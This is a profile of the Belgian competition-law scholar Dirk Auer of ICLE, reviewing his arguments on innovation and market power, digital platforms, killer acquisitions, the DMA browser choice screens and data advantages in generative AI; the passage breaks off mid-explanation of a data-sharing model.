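# Dirk Auer: a competition-law scholar's path from digital platforms to AI

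## Who is Dirk Auer, and how did he come to direct competition policy at ICLE?

Dirk Auer is a Belgian-trained scholar of competition law, the law against cartels, abuses of market power and harmful mergers, which Americans call antitrust. He directs competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a nonprofit research centre based in Portland, Oregon. He lives in Belgium, as he told a US House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dirk Auer* (2025), and teaches European competition law at the University of Liège. Most of his writing concerns large digital platforms and the EU's treatment of them, and he has since applied parts of it to generative AI.

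People who follow AI policy mostly encounter Auer's name in discussions of mergers and deals that resemble them. A large company can hire away a start-up's team (an "acqui-hire") or form a partnership with the start-up instead of buying it, and competition authorities then have to decide whether merger law covers the deal. Informa's speaker page *Dirk Auer* lists him in a session on that question at the AI Regulation Forum in Brussels in September 2026. ICLE and the University of Liège Institute for EU Legal Studies scheduled a Brussels conference for 2 November 2026, "The Future of EU Competition Law: Regulating at Machine Speed?" According to Analysis Group's *Competition Expert Pierre Régibeau to Speak at Conference* (2026), the agenda covered the same AI deals, along with the EU's Article 102, which forbids the abuse of a dominant position, and its Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed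 duties on the largest platforms.

### Training and posts

Auer earned his law degree, specialising in European law, from the Catholic University of Louvain (UCLouvain) in 2010. He then completed two LL.M.s (master's degrees in law), at Liège in 2011 and the University of Chicago in 2014. ICLE's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (2022) gives these dates and adds that he worked in the competition practices of two international law firms. In the acknowledgements to his thesis, *Innovation Defenses and Competition Laws* (2019), Auer credits his supervisor, Nicolas Petit, with finding him his first job in practice, urging him to go to Chicago and offering him a start in academia.

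Auer's time at Chicago influenced him. He studied there under Randal Picker, who later sat on his thesis committee. The Chicago school of law and economics judges legal rules by their economic effects and tends to distrust intervention in markets. Auer writes in the same acknowledgements that this approach may have lost popularity but "has never been so essential".

Back in Belgium, he became a research fellow at the Liège Competition and Innovation Institute (LCII), where he spent more than four years on his doctorate. He joined ICLE as a senior fellow in October 2018 and defended his thesis at Liège in November 2019. In January 2022 ICLE promoted him to director of competition policy, succeeding Samuel Bowman, to lead its competition work in the United States, the United Kingdom, Europe and beyond. His statement on taking the job seems to outline his work over the following years. He said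 that European policymakers were using competition law for political ends and that some American lawmakers and enforcers seemed to be abandoning the consumer welfare standard.

Auer teaches two courses in French at Liège, one on European competition law and one on its economics. He previously taught American law at UCLouvain and advanced competition law at EDHEC Business School, according to ICLE's current profile, *Dirk Auer*. LCII's page, *AUER Dirk*, is out of date and still lists him as a senior fellow at ICLE.

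### What competition law asks, and what mistakes cost

A competition case starts with a theory of harm, which is the authority's explanation of how a practice or merger damages competition. That explanation usually depends on market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing so many customers that the change becomes unprofitable. In both the EU and the United States, it is legal to have market power but illegal to gain or keep it by certain means.

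Under the consumer welfare standard, authorities judge conduct by its effect on consumers, through price, quality and innovation. Many lawyers take "consumer welfare" to mean what buyers gain. Others take it to mean total surplus, the combined gains of buyers and sellers, and Auer defends that reading in his thesis. A practice that merely moves €10 million from customers to a monopolist is harmful under the first reading but not the second, because total surplus stays the same.

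Authorities and courts work from partial and often conflicting evidence, so they sometimes condemn harmless conduct or allow harmful conduct. Lawyers call the losses from these mistakes error costs. In an influential 1984 article centered on error costs, Frank Easterbrook, a Chicago law professor who soon afterwards became a federal judge, argued that enforcers should excuse conduct when in doubt.

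An invented example shows the reasoning. Suppose 100 firms use the same kind of exclusive contract. Eighty of the contracts are worth €5 million each to society, and the other 20 do €10 million of damage each. Banning them all would cost €400 million in lost benefits, while allowing them all would cost €200 million in damage. Investigating every contract, at €1 million each and with the right answer four times in five, would cost €220 million. That is €80 million for useful contracts wrongly banned, €40 million for harmful ones wrongly allowed and €100 million for the investigations. Allowing them all is therefore the cheapest option, by €20 million. If each harmful contract did €25 million of damage instead, investigation would be the cheapest at €280 million, compared with €400 million for a ban and €500 million for allowing them all.

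So the method itself is neutral, and the leniency has to come from a belief about the numbers. Auer offers one, arguing that a lost chance to innovate may not return for a long time, whereas an authority that holds back can usually still step in later. This is plausible when an authority can reverse a practice's effects, but much weaker when rivals have left the market in the meantime and nobody is waiting to replace them.

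### The thesis: a case for market power

The thesis is subtitled *The Case for Market Power*, and its argument rests on a problem of timing. Innovations depend on information, which costs almost nothing to copy once it has been produced. The best price for society is then close to zero, but an inventor who expects that price has little reason to start. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that "the profitability of invention requires a nonoptimal allocation of resources". Society therefore wants to promise a reward before the invention, but is tempted to take it away afterwards. Auer calls this the ex ante/ex post trade-off and compares it to ransom demands, where paying frees one hostage but encourages the next kidnapping.

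Risk makes the temptation stronger. The Ford Motor Company launched eight other models before the Model T, and the profits on a successful product also have to cover the losses on failed ones. An authority that looks only at the successful product will think its profits excessive.

The central concept of the thesis is appropriability, the share of an innovation's social value that the innovator captures. In Auer's example, 100 people would each pay 10 to see a film. The producer earns the full 1,000 if copyright prevents all piracy, but appropriability falls to 50% if half the audience pirates the film. Patents and copyright are the usual ways to increase appropriability, but the surveys Auer cites found that outside a few industries, such as pharmaceuticals and chemicals, firms rate secrecy and a head start over imitators above patents. Firms also rely on controlling complementary products,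 which customers need alongside the innovation. That control can involve tying one product to another or refusing to supply rivals, practices that competition authorities investigate. Auer defines an innovation defence as covering situations where a restriction of competition is necessary to produce a socially desirable innovation.

Economists have long disagreed about whether market power encourages innovation. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist known for "creative destruction", thought large firms with market power were better placed to innovate because they have easier access to capital and lose less to imitators. Arrow thought competitive markets would do better, since a monopolist's new product eats into the profits of its old one, while a newcomer has no such profits to lose. Later empirical work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues found an inverted U, with the most innovation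 at intermediate levels of competition. In *Structuralist Innovation* (2018), an article drawn from his doctoral research, Auer concludes that no market structure, explicitly including monopoly, is always best. He criticizes the European Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, which he says repeatedly assumes that fewer firms must mean less innovation. He also distinguishes competition *in* a market from competition *for* it, as when Apple, which had never sold a phone, overturned BlackBerry's commanding position with the iPhone.

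In *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow*, the American antitrust scholar Jonathan Baker (2007) takes the opposite emphasis, arguing that antitrust enforcement fosters innovation. He cites the economist Massimo Motta, who sees only one robust finding, that monopoly does worse than competitive structures. A firm with market power can also use it to keep out the next inventor, who might otherwise ruin it. In a footnote to the 2018 article, Auer acknowledges that the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston found a similar problem with exclusive contracts, which raise an innovator's profits but are unlikely to raise the incentive to innovate, because they block better rivals. He answers that their model rests on narrow assumptions. In the thesis he adds that follow-on innovation needs a first innovation. That is true, but it justifies a restriction only if the first innovation would not have happened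 without the restriction, which is hard to observe.

Auer illustrates the trade-off with a firm that designs car technology and must choose among four levels of ambition. These are his invented figures, with the firm's profit calculated for three levels of appropriability:

| Level | Cost of inventing | Value to society | Profit at 50% | Profit at 65% | Profit at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (city car) | 100 | 220 | 10 | 43 | 120 |
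| II (larger car) | 110 | 236 | 8 | 43.4 | 126 |
| III (upmarket car) | 120 | 246 | 3 | 39.9 | 126 |
| IV (luxury SUV) | 130 | 252 | −4 | 33.8 | 122 |

At 50% the firm stops at level I, although level II would add 16 to society's benefit for a cost of 10. If a restriction of competition raises the firm's share to 65%, level II becomes the most profitable choice. But restrictions also cause deadweight loss, the value of sales lost because prices are too high, which Auer sets at 2 for every five percentage points of appropriability. Society therefore ends up with 120 either way (220 minus 100 without the restriction, 236 minus 110 minus 6 with it). Auer breaks the tie with Easterbrook's rule and lets the firm restrict competition.

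The example is neat, but the tie depends on its assumptions. If he had set the deadweight loss at 3 instead of 2, the restriction would leave society with 117 and the authority should forbid it. The choice of total surplus matters even more, because an authority that cares about buyers would not see a tie. Everybody other than the firm keeps 110 of the value created without the restriction and 82.6 with it, before subtracting any share of the deadweight loss.

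Auer deliberately leaves transfers from buyers to sellers out of the calculation. He argues that patents and copyright also sacrifice buyers' short-run gains to encourage invention, and that counting the transfers would rule out innovations that make society as a whole richer. He also notes that the Commission's guidance on abuse of dominance accepts efficiency arguments only where consumers suffer no net harm. Taken literally, that condition would exclude many of the cases he has in mind. He thinks the EU courts have left the Commission free to change the condition.

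For actual cases, he proposes asking whether the restriction was necessary for the innovation and whether the innovation's net benefit exceeds the harm from the restriction. To judge necessity, an authority would compare the firm's revenue with and without the practice, find out what the firm invested, estimate how likely success looked beforehand (the success rate of similar projects might serve as a proxy), and check whether the expected return covered the investment. If it did so only with the restriction, the restriction was necessary. The restriction may also have been necessary for a project that would have been profitable without it, since the firm might otherwise have settled for a less ambitious version, as the car designer does at 50%.

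Auer rightly doesn't expect regulators to make these calculations with confidence. He calls applying the framework directly "extremely challenging" and offers it as a mental map that could at least expose bad presumptions. In its modest form, authorities would only have to check whether an innovative firm has earned a return that reflects the risks it took. To show that they seldom do this, he searched European competition decisions for terms from innovation economics, such as "sunk costs" and "lead time", and read how the Commission dealt with the arguments. He found that it dismissed defendants' incentives but paid attention to those of their rivals. A word search is decent evidence of how officials write but weaker evidence of what they weighed, though his reading of individual cases helps.

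### ICLE and its money

Geoffrey Manne founded ICLE in 2009, after teaching law and economics at Lewis & Clark Law School and working in Microsoft's legal department. The centre describes its mission as promoting "the use of law & economics methodologies to inform public policy debates". Its staff and affiliated academics write papers, submit comments to regulators, organise conferences and testify to legislatures. Their work covers antitrust, telecoms, intellectual property and financial regulation. Auer publishes most of his shorter pieces on Truth on the Market, a law-and-economics blog.

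Companies with a stake in these debates help fund them. InfluenceWatch, an online directory of advocacy groups, reports that ICLE does not disclose its donors, but it identifies three grants from the givers' tax filings: $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021, and in 2022 $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. Google's funding of research has drawn sharper criticism. The report *Google Academics Inc* counted 113 Google-funded studies on antitrust, by far its largest category, and dated the start of the wave to 2011, when American enforcers were beginning to scrutinise the company. It lists among them a paper by Manne and Joshua Wright, subtitled "The Case Against the Case Against Google". Auer had no part in that paper and joined ICLE seven years later.

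ICLE attaches a funding disclosure to its work. In the notice on Auer's 2018 article, which criticises the Commission's decision to fine Google over Android, ICLE acknowledges money from "numerous companies and individuals, including Google, as well as several of its competitors". It describes the support as unrestricted unless otherwise noted and says that the views are the author's own. The notice names no competitor and gives no amounts. Unrestricted money makes it less likely that a donor bought a given conclusion, but it does not stop donors from choosing a centre whose conclusions they can already predict.

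Auer's doctorate also had corporate funding. According to his thesis, it was financed by a grant from Qualcomm, a chipmaker that spent part of those years defending itself against an antitrust suit by the US Federal Trade Commission. Anyone can check the car example by redoing the sums, so the funding matters less there than where readers have to take his word, as with his choice of which decisions to call typical of the Commission.

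## What did he argue about digital platforms before turning to generative AI?

Auer makes his arguments about platforms in American law reviews, usually with Geoffrey Manne, and in shorter form on Truth on the Market, a blog where lawyers and economists comment on competition cases and regulation. His archive there shows at least 60 posts since the summer of 2020. Most respond to a recent ruling or bill, though one is a short story about Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, going out to dinner in 2007. The archive has a gap covering most of 2025, followed by 22 posts in 2026 up to the start of December. Five of those 22 have AI in the title, and the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) comes up more often.

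His general case about platforms is older. He set most of it out in 2021, in two long articles and a blog post.

### Dystopia, nostalgia and data

In *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, Manne and Auer (2021) accuse their field of two biases. They use "dystopia" for the tendency to claim that new business conduct will give a technology unprecedented power to harm competition, even though similar technologies turned out fine. They use "nostalgia" for the assumption that changing a business practice will hurt competition because the old practice seemed to serve it. They think both biases lead to precaution, such as proposals to make large firms prove their conduct harmless.

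Their opponents are more careful than the word "dystopia" suggests. In a 2019 report for the European Commission, Jacques Crémer and two co-authors argued that strong network effects and high entry barriers had changed the balance of error costs. Authorities might therefore "err on the side of disallowing" suspect conduct in highly concentrated markets. Auer also weighs error costs, but he has a different belief about how quickly such markets correct themselves, so a lot depends on the evidence about that.

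Some of that evidence is historical. Manne and Auer begin with *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which forecast that growth would hit the planet's limits within a hundred years if it continued on the same path. They note that the world economy has since kept growing, while extreme poverty and famine have declined. But fifty years is rather early to judge a hundred-year forecast, and this one has little to do with competition.

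Microsoft, a better example, dominated desktop operating systems in the 1990s, and critics feared that it would use Windows to take over browsers, media players and emerging internet markets. Manne and Auer's summary, *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* (Truth on the Market, 2021), puts Windows computers' share of internet traffic at about 94% in January 2009 and about 31% just over a decade later, when Android had 41% and Apple's iOS 16%. American and European authorities had both brought cases against Microsoft, but Manne and Auer think the remedies were too weak to explain the change. If the cases did restrain Microsoft, they argue, it must have been through deterrence, which would mean that existing law already works.

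The traffic figures mostly reflect people going online by phone instead of through Windows. Apple's desktop system had about 7%, so Windows had roughly four-fifths of the traffic from the two desktop systems. This fits the authors' view that challengers come from unexpected directions, but the challenge took a long time, since the 94% figure dates from more than ten years after the US government sued Microsoft. Existing law also deters only if somebody enforces it. The authors seem to accept this, as they don't call the Microsoft cases misguided.

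The article's discussion of data network effects matters most for Auer's later work. Under this theory, a search engine with more users records more searches and clicks, which its engineers use to improve the results. Better results attract users from rivals, so the leader collects even more data while its rivals collect less. Eventually a newcomer can't produce good results, because it lacks the data that only good results would bring in.

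An ordinary network effect is direct, in that a telephone becomes more useful when more people own one. A search engine's data loop is less direct. It works only if extra data noticeably improves the product and the improvement noticeably attracts users. Manne and Auer prefer to call it learning by doing, where the gains come early and then fade. In their example from aircraft manufacturing, the labour needed for the Nth airframe of a given type was proportional to N^(−1/3), so the eighth took half as much labour as the first and the thousandth took a tenth.

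They found six empirical papers on the value of additional data:

- Enric Junqué de Fortuny and colleagues looked at nine prediction tasks, from book reviews to bank transactions, and found that accuracy kept improving with more data, but by less each time.
- Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found that search engines' results did not get worse when the companies stored data for shorter periods.
- Maximilian Schaefer and colleagues found that Yahoo's results improved with longer records of a user's earlier searches, again with diminishing returns.
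- Patrick Bajari and colleagues found that Amazon forecast demand better with a longer sales history, with diminishing returns, but generally no better with data on more products.
- Nico Neumann, Tucker and Timothy Whitfield found that advertising profiles bought from data brokers were often too inaccurate to be worth their cost.
- Jörg Claussen and colleagues found rapidly diminishing returns when a German news site used readers' past visits to choose articles for them.

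Tucker, an economist who co-wrote two of these papers, concluded from the wider literature that there is "little evidence of economies of scale and scope in digital data".

This is reasonable evidence against the idea that data gives ever-increasing returns, but weaker evidence about whether a leader's data keeps newcomers out. Manne and Auer object that the Yahoo study, which they list as a possible exception, measures the effect of knowing more about each user and provides little evidence about the effect of having more users. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the German news study, which they cite in support of their view. The studies also mostly observe companies that already have plenty of data. If ten times more data raises quality only from 90 to 91, the leader gains little, but a newcomer starting with no data still has to reach 90.

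Manne and Auer answer that 90 is within reach. They cite a figure that Bing handled about a quarter of American searches in 2018. Bing also had Microsoft's money and engineers behind it, so they think it lost to Google because people preferred Google. They also point out that Facebook overtook MySpace despite starting with much less data, and that Airbnb, Uber and TikTok began with little or none. These examples are good evidence that a new kind of service can succeed without an incumbent's data, but weaker evidence that a newcomer trying to do the same job as the incumbent can.

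### Why a dominant platform might still be easy to displace

In *The Contestable Platform Paradox*, Auer (2021) offers an explanation other than data for why single companies have such large shares of search or social networking, and it doesn't need barriers to entry. If services are free and take a minute to join, and people have similar tastes, nearly everybody will choose a service that is slightly better than the others. Software can serve additional users quickly, so the best service can take them all. Its share will then be close to 100%, although its users would leave just as readily for something better.

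Auer traces the idea to Joseph Bertrand, a French mathematician who in 1883 criticised Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of competition between two sellers. In Cournot's model, each seller chooses how much to produce, which leaves prices above cost. Bertrand assumed instead that sellers compete on price. If a product costs 5 to make and both sellers charge 8, either can charge 7.99 and take every customer, and the undercutting stops only at 5. Two sellers are enough for a fully competitive price. In the early 1980s the American economist William Baumol argued that even one may be enough, because a monopolist has to charge a competitive price if another company can enter the market, undercut it and leave again without losing money. Economists call such a market contestable.

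Auer thinks online platforms come closer to this than critics admit. Changing a default search engine takes a couple of clicks, and people can join TikTok without closing their Facebook accounts. Capacity rarely holds a platform back either. Zoom went from about 10 million daily users in early 2020 to more than 300 million by late April without turning people away or significantly raising its price. (Zoom was counting meeting participants, so somebody in three meetings counted three times, but the growth was real.)

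Besides mobile users and spare capacity, Baumol's argument requires that an entrant be able to leave without loss, but a company that builds a search engine and fails can't recover most of what it spent. In that case, Bertrand's price war can even discourage entry, because a newcomer that expects the incumbent to match its offer at once won't expect to earn its investment back.

Google's spending also casts doubt on the argument. Manne and Auer use the company's accounts to show that many of its costs don't shrink as it grows. Its largest expense, about a quarter of the total, is payments to other firms. Some of these are for advertising space, and others go to browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers that give people access to Google's search. If users preferred Google and could reach it in two clicks, it is hard to see why Google would pay so much for that access.

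There is also some tension with what Auer says about data. If everybody chooses the slightly better service, a slight advantage from data may be enough to keep them, even if the returns to data diminish steeply. An entrant would have to win users some other way. DuckDuckGo offers more privacy but, as Manne and Auer acknowledge, remains very far behind Google. TikTok did much better with a different kind of product.

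Auer argues that critics are too quick to assume online markets aren't contestable, though he doesn't claim they are perfectly contestable. He is right that a large market share can't settle the question. An authority would have to find out how hard it is to enter the particular market, and this may differ between video apps and search.

### Buying start-ups, and sometimes burying them

Challengers can't put competitive pressure on an incumbent that buys them while they are small. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) describe the worst case, in which a company buys a start-up solely to shut down its competing project.

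Suppose a drug company earns 100 from a medicine. If a start-up launches a rival medicine, competition will leave the incumbent with 40 and the start-up with 30. The incumbent would pay up to 60 to prevent the launch, and the start-up would accept anything above 30. Both gain from a deal at 45, but patients miss out on lower prices. The buyer has little reason to finish the new medicine, because it would mostly take sales from the old one. Kenneth Arrow's point about monopolists also applies here, to an invention that another firm has already begun.

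Cunningham and her co-authors tested the theory on pharmaceutical acquisitions. Development continued on 17.5% of acquired projects when the buyer had no overlapping product, but on only 13.4% when it had one. They considered several innocent explanations for the difference. If buyers had wanted the technology, similar drugs should have followed, but none did. If buyers had wanted the staff, they should have kept them, but according to slides by Cunningham and colleagues, most left and those who stayed became less productive.

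Cunningham and colleagues estimated how common killer acquisitions are. They assumed that buyers continue none of the projects they buy to kill and 17.5% of the others, which is the normal rate. On that assumption, 23.4% of overlapping deals must be killer acquisitions to bring the average continuation rate down to 13.4%. Overlapping deals make up 22.7% of all deals, so killer acquisitions make up 5.3% of the total, or about 46 a year. Using the 19.9% continuation rate of projects that nobody acquired instead raises the estimate to 7.4%, or 63 a year. They also found that these deals occur disproportionately just below the size at which they would attract antitrust scrutiny, which is unlikely to be chance.

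Manne, Bowman and Auer (2022), in *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, accept that there is some evidence of this in pharmaceuticals, but not that it justifies tougher merger rules for technology. Their main worry is that such rules would reduce investment in start-ups. Investors get their money back when a start-up lists on a stock exchange or is bought, and buyouts are far more common. Between 2010 and 2018 there were 21,844 acquisitions of technology start-ups and 331 stock-market listings of technology companies. Making start-ups harder to sell would therefore lower the return investors can expect.

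The paper cites a study of 48 countries by Gordon Phillips and Alexei Zhdanov, who found that venture capital grew about 40–50% more in countries that passed laws favourable to takeovers than in those that did not. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer found that in the year after a large technology company bought a start-up, the number of venture deals in the same line of business rose by 20.2% on average. When they tried to isolate the effect of the acquisition itself, they found a rise of 4.9% in the quarter it took place.

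So the prospect of a sale probably encourages investment. But the 21,844 acquisitions include every kind of buyer, and a rule aimed at a few dominant platforms wouldn't affect most of them. Studies of large platforms conflict. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that investment in similar start-ups fell after Google or Facebook made an acquisition, an effect they call a "kill zone". Manne and colleagues criticize the model behind this finding, partly convincingly. The model assumes that enthusiasts avoid a new platform because they expect an incumbent to buy it and absorb its features, but Kamepalli and colleagues give no evidence that they do. Counting deals can't settle the argument, because investors might be funding more start-ups designed to appeal to Google as a buyer and fewer designed to replace it.

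Manne and colleagues stress that killer acquisitions are rare. They argue that if 5.3–7.4% of deals are harmful, at least 92.6% are not, and that there is no practical way to tell the two apart beforehand. But an authority could start with overlapping deals, of which 23–33% are killer acquisitions by the same estimates. That share is too small to justify a ban but large enough to justify a closer look, especially when the buyer faces little competition.

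Their point about technology is stronger. Regulators approve a drug for a specific disease, so an overlap between two companies' drugs is fairly easy to see, but when Facebook bought Instagram, it was unclear whether a photo-sharing app would ever compete with Facebook. Large platforms also tend to absorb what they buy instead of closing it, as Crémer and his co-authors acknowledge. Manne and colleagues add that the buyer may be better at running the business, an idea they take from a 1965 article by Henry Manne. They doubt that Instagram or YouTube would have grown into strong rivals alone. Nobody can check whether those companies would have, but the same uncertainty makes it hard to show that Facebook removed a competitor. *Killing Innovation*, a later article about pharmaceuticals, argues that few factors reliably identify a killer acquisition and that stricter review would mainly raise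 costs for legitimate deals.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that even killer acquisitions can encourage innovation, because the start-up in the example receives 45 instead of 30. Cunningham and her co-authors accept that this makes the overall effect on society ambiguous, but a reward for inventing a medicine is worth much less to society if patients never get it.

### The browser dispute

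The DMA is close to what Manne and Auer mean by precaution. The Commission designates companies that control an important route between businesses and users as gatekeepers, and the Act's duties then apply to them without proof of harm in each case. One of these duties tests Auer's claim that people can easily switch. Since March 2024, iPhone users in the EU have had to choose a default browser from a list. The list appears when they first open Safari, Apple's own browser, according to Apple's *About the browser choice screen in the EU*.

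In its April 2026 review of the Act, the European Commission (2026) called it "fit for purpose", partly on the grounds that more people were choosing alternative browsers and search engines. Auer replied with a post titled "We Measured Europe's Browser Revolution. Bring a Magnifying Glass." He found only "a ripple" in the browsing data, not the "surge" the Commission had described, and use of most browsers had apparently not changed.

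Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has much more impressive figures, which Radic (2026) reports sceptically in *If at First Consumers Don't Switch, Regulate Again*. Mozilla says people have selected Firefox on a DMA choice screen more than 6 million times, and estimates that it has 113% more daily iOS users in the EU than it would have had without the Act.

Both accounts can be true. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so 6 million selections is roughly one for every 75 people, and some users will have chosen twice or gone back to Safari. If a browser has 1% of a market, an increase of 113% takes it to 2.1%. That could make a big difference to a small company while barely changing the overall market. Mozilla's *Browser choice?* also credits new features, as well as the choice screens, for a 99% rise in Firefox's daily users in Germany.

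Earlier experience supports Auer's caution. The Commission made Microsoft offer users a choice of browsers in 2010. In *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two*, Vasquez Duque (2026) argues that competition lawyers merely assumed for over a decade that this had worked. He adds that people have misread a study of Google's later choice screen on Android as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's market share.

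Browser shares are a good way to check the Commission's claim of a surge, particularly if researchers compare the EU with similar countries that have no choice screen, but they are a poor way to judge the Act as a whole. Somebody who looks at the list and picks Safari has made a choice, but the market shares stay the same. Shares also don't measure changes in how companies treat their users. For example, Mozilla's *Over The Edge 2.0* describes misleading prompts in Windows that Microsoft has dropped in Europe but kept elsewhere, though Mozilla, as a rival, has an interest in the subject. Shares also leave out the costs, such as the additional consent forms and reduced functions that Auer complains about in earlier posts. Euronews (2026) reports that investigations are taking twice as long as their 12-month target, so some of the Act's effects may not have arrived yet.

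Auer's own theory limits what he can conclude from the ripple. If a dominant product can hold its share in a contestable market, stable browser shares don't show that the Act has failed to make the market contestable. They may mean that most people preferred Safari or Chrome all along, which would support him. The increase in Firefox users suggests that the default setting was holding at least some people back, and Hunt, Luca and Petrie, in a paper on the choice screens, note that regulators worry about defaults even when switching is possible. (Petrie works at Mozilla.)

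The Act itself does little to settle the argument. In a white paper, ICLE objects that the Act contains no way to determine when a digital market has become fair or contestable enough. The objection is a good one, because without one the Commission can call almost any increase a success and its critics can dismiss it as too small.

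## How did he carry the argument about data over to generative AI?

Auer was already writing about AI policy in March 2021, some 20 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Encouraging AI adoption by EU SMEs* (Watney and Auer, 2021), published by the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, advises the EU on how to get small and medium-sized firms to use AI. It covers tools that spot anomalies in data, forecast cash flow or answer routine customer questions, but not generative AI, which produces text or images on request.

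Watney and Auer argue that rules meant to reduce AI's risks also slow its adoption, and that small firms suffer most because compliance is largely a fixed cost. For example, a hypothetical rule that costs every firm €100,000 would take up 10% of revenue for a firm with €1 million in sales, but only 0.01% for a firm with €1 billion.

Auer and his co-authors treat data much as his thesis treats inventions, as something that is cheap to copy and that firms have little reason to produce without a reward. They therefore want governments to buy data from willing firms and put it in public trusts, rather than force firms to share it. They also recommend public investment in open-source AI platforms.

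They expected small firms to get most of their AI from outside suppliers, especially American platforms, and thought large platforms would probably keep many of the technology's "most eye-catching use cases". Then OpenAI, which had no such platform, released the most eye-catching use so far, and Auer drew a lesson about data from it.

### The argument from ChatGPT

Manne and Auer (2024) argue in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* that data gives incumbents a much smaller advantage than competition authorities assume. They say many authorities believe that the data that entrenches a company in one market also helps it dominate neighbouring ones. If that were right, Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple should have led in generative AI. But the breakthrough came from OpenAI, even though those four companies had worked on AI for a decade or so and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of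 real chats.

They put ChatGPT's share of the market at about 60%. In April 2023 it had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. People searched for ChatGPT nine times as often as for Bard worldwide, and 14 times as often in the United States. Start-ups led in image generation too, although Google and Meta had enormous collections of pictures and video.

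These figures describe a very young market. Google had announced Bard only that February, and the Similarweb article that supplied the visitor numbers reported in its headline that Bard grew by 187% the next month. Auer and his colleagues reused the 60% figure in July 2024 and called it a share of visits to online AI tools, which is not quite a market share. Truth on the Market's *Don't Believe the Hype (on Competition and AI)* (2024), a post Auer co-wrote that August, gives 69.9% for June.

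A single counterexample, such as OpenAI, is enough to refute the claim that data decides which companies win, but the authorities mostly made a weaker claim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for instance, said that AI "may further lock in" the dominance of large companies that control data and computing power. OpenAI's success doesn't refute that, because the company could have succeeded despite a real disadvantage in data.

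Developers trained the early chatbots mostly on public text from the internet, so OpenAI didn't need Google's search records or Meta's chats. This shows that the incumbents' private data wasn't essential, but a newcomer might still need the public text. If more publishers charged for access to it, a newcomer's funding would matter more.

Manne and Auer also object to calling data a barrier to entry. They argue that companies use data to make their products better or cheaper, so if data is a barrier, any improvement is one too, and authorities would be treating competition itself as a problem. This is a fair warning against punishing a company for having good data. But an authority reviewing a merger has to predict whether newcomers could enter the market afterwards, even if the incumbent got ahead by improving its products. Abbott (2026) offers a more useful test in *AI, Antitrust, and the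 Mirage of Data Dominance*, where he counts something as a barrier only if it durably keeps rivals from entering and expanding, not merely because it costs them money.

### Five lessons about data

Manne and Auer draw these lessons from the episode and from the older studies of data that they reviewed in 2021:

- Data can be very valuable, but its benefits tend to diminish past some threshold, so having enough matters more than having the most.
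- A platform's ability to generate valuable information doesn't depend on how many users it has or how much data it has already acquired.
- The most important datasets aren't always private property.
- Technology and engineering decisions do far more than the amount of data to determine how much valuable information a platform generates.
- How a platform uses data arguably matters more than what data it has, or how much.

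To illustrate the first lesson, suppose a model's error rate, in percent, is 10 divided by the square root of the amount of data. Going from 1 unit of data to 4 cuts the error by five percentage points, from 10% to 5%. Adding 300 units to an existing 100 cuts it by only half a point, from 1% to 0.5%.

Half a point matters more to some customers than to others. Somebody asking for recipes won't notice it, but a company that processes a million invoices will have 5,000 mistakes to correct instead of 10,000. And half a point could win the whole market if everybody picks the best product, as they do in Auer's own account of online platforms.

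The second lesson goes too far. Manne and Auer themselves mention Grammarly, a writing assistant that learns from users' corrections to improve its suggestions for everyone. More users should mean more corrections, even if it takes good engineering to make them useful.

Some of their evidence on generative AI is also thin. They say that firms like OpenAI train their models largely on public datasets, and give GSM8K as an example. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that OpenAI itself commissioned, and nobody could train a chatbot on those alone. They also cite Emu, an image generator that improved greatly after extra training on a small set of beautiful pictures. But Emu came from Meta, whose researchers had first trained it on 1.1 billion images, so the small dataset was enough only for the final stage of training.

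Their emphasis on engineering has held up better. Goldstein and Salib (2026), a philosopher and a law professor, argue that AI companies now compete to build the best virtual environments for training models rather than to collect the most data. If so, a rival would need to match those environments, and a larger archive of web pages wouldn't help it much. Goldstein and Salib even suggest that a little market power in AI might be good, which is close to the argument of Auer's thesis.

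### The decisions he criticises

Manne and Auer trace the authorities' belief partly to the Furman Report, a 2019 review of digital competition for the UK government by a panel led by the economist Jason Furman. The panel concluded that data might give an incumbent an "unmatchable advantage". Manne and Auer point out that the report's section on data cites only two empirical studies, which contradict each other. That is a good criticism of a report that influenced so much policy. They acknowledge, however, that the panel urged caution before forcing companies to share data. The panel also suggested that existing large companies might be best placed to benefit from AI, which looked like a mistake in early 2024.

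Their other main examples are two merger cases. In 2020 the European Commission let Google buy Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, on condition that Google not use Fitbit's data for its advertising platform. In 2022 the FTC tried to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. It argued in part that Meta could use what it knew about headset users to outcompete other fitness apps. Manne and Auer say both authorities relied on theories about data that had little or no empirical support.

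They introduce such cases by saying that authorities have "prevented" large platforms from buying smaller firms, but Google bought Fitbit, and Meta bought Within after a judge refused to block the deal. ChatGPT also provides little evidence about Google and Fitbit, because the Commission was worried that health data would strengthen Google in advertising, where it was already very strong. OpenAI's success shows that incumbents can fail to take over a *new* market, which is closer to what the FTC feared in virtual reality.

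### When sharing data helps

If data does entrench a leading company, an authority could make that company share it. Manne and Auer argue against mandatory sharing using a 2023 model by the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in which companies improve their products by learning from customers. Companies learn both across users, as with Grammarly's corrections, and within a single user, as when a music service learns one listener's taste.

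In the model, a customer brings a company data as well as the price of today's sale. Suppose the data is worth €3 in future profit. Two evenly matched companies will then each charge up to €3 less to win the customer. If the law makes the winner hand the data to the loser, winning no longer brings an advantage, so the customer pays €3 more.

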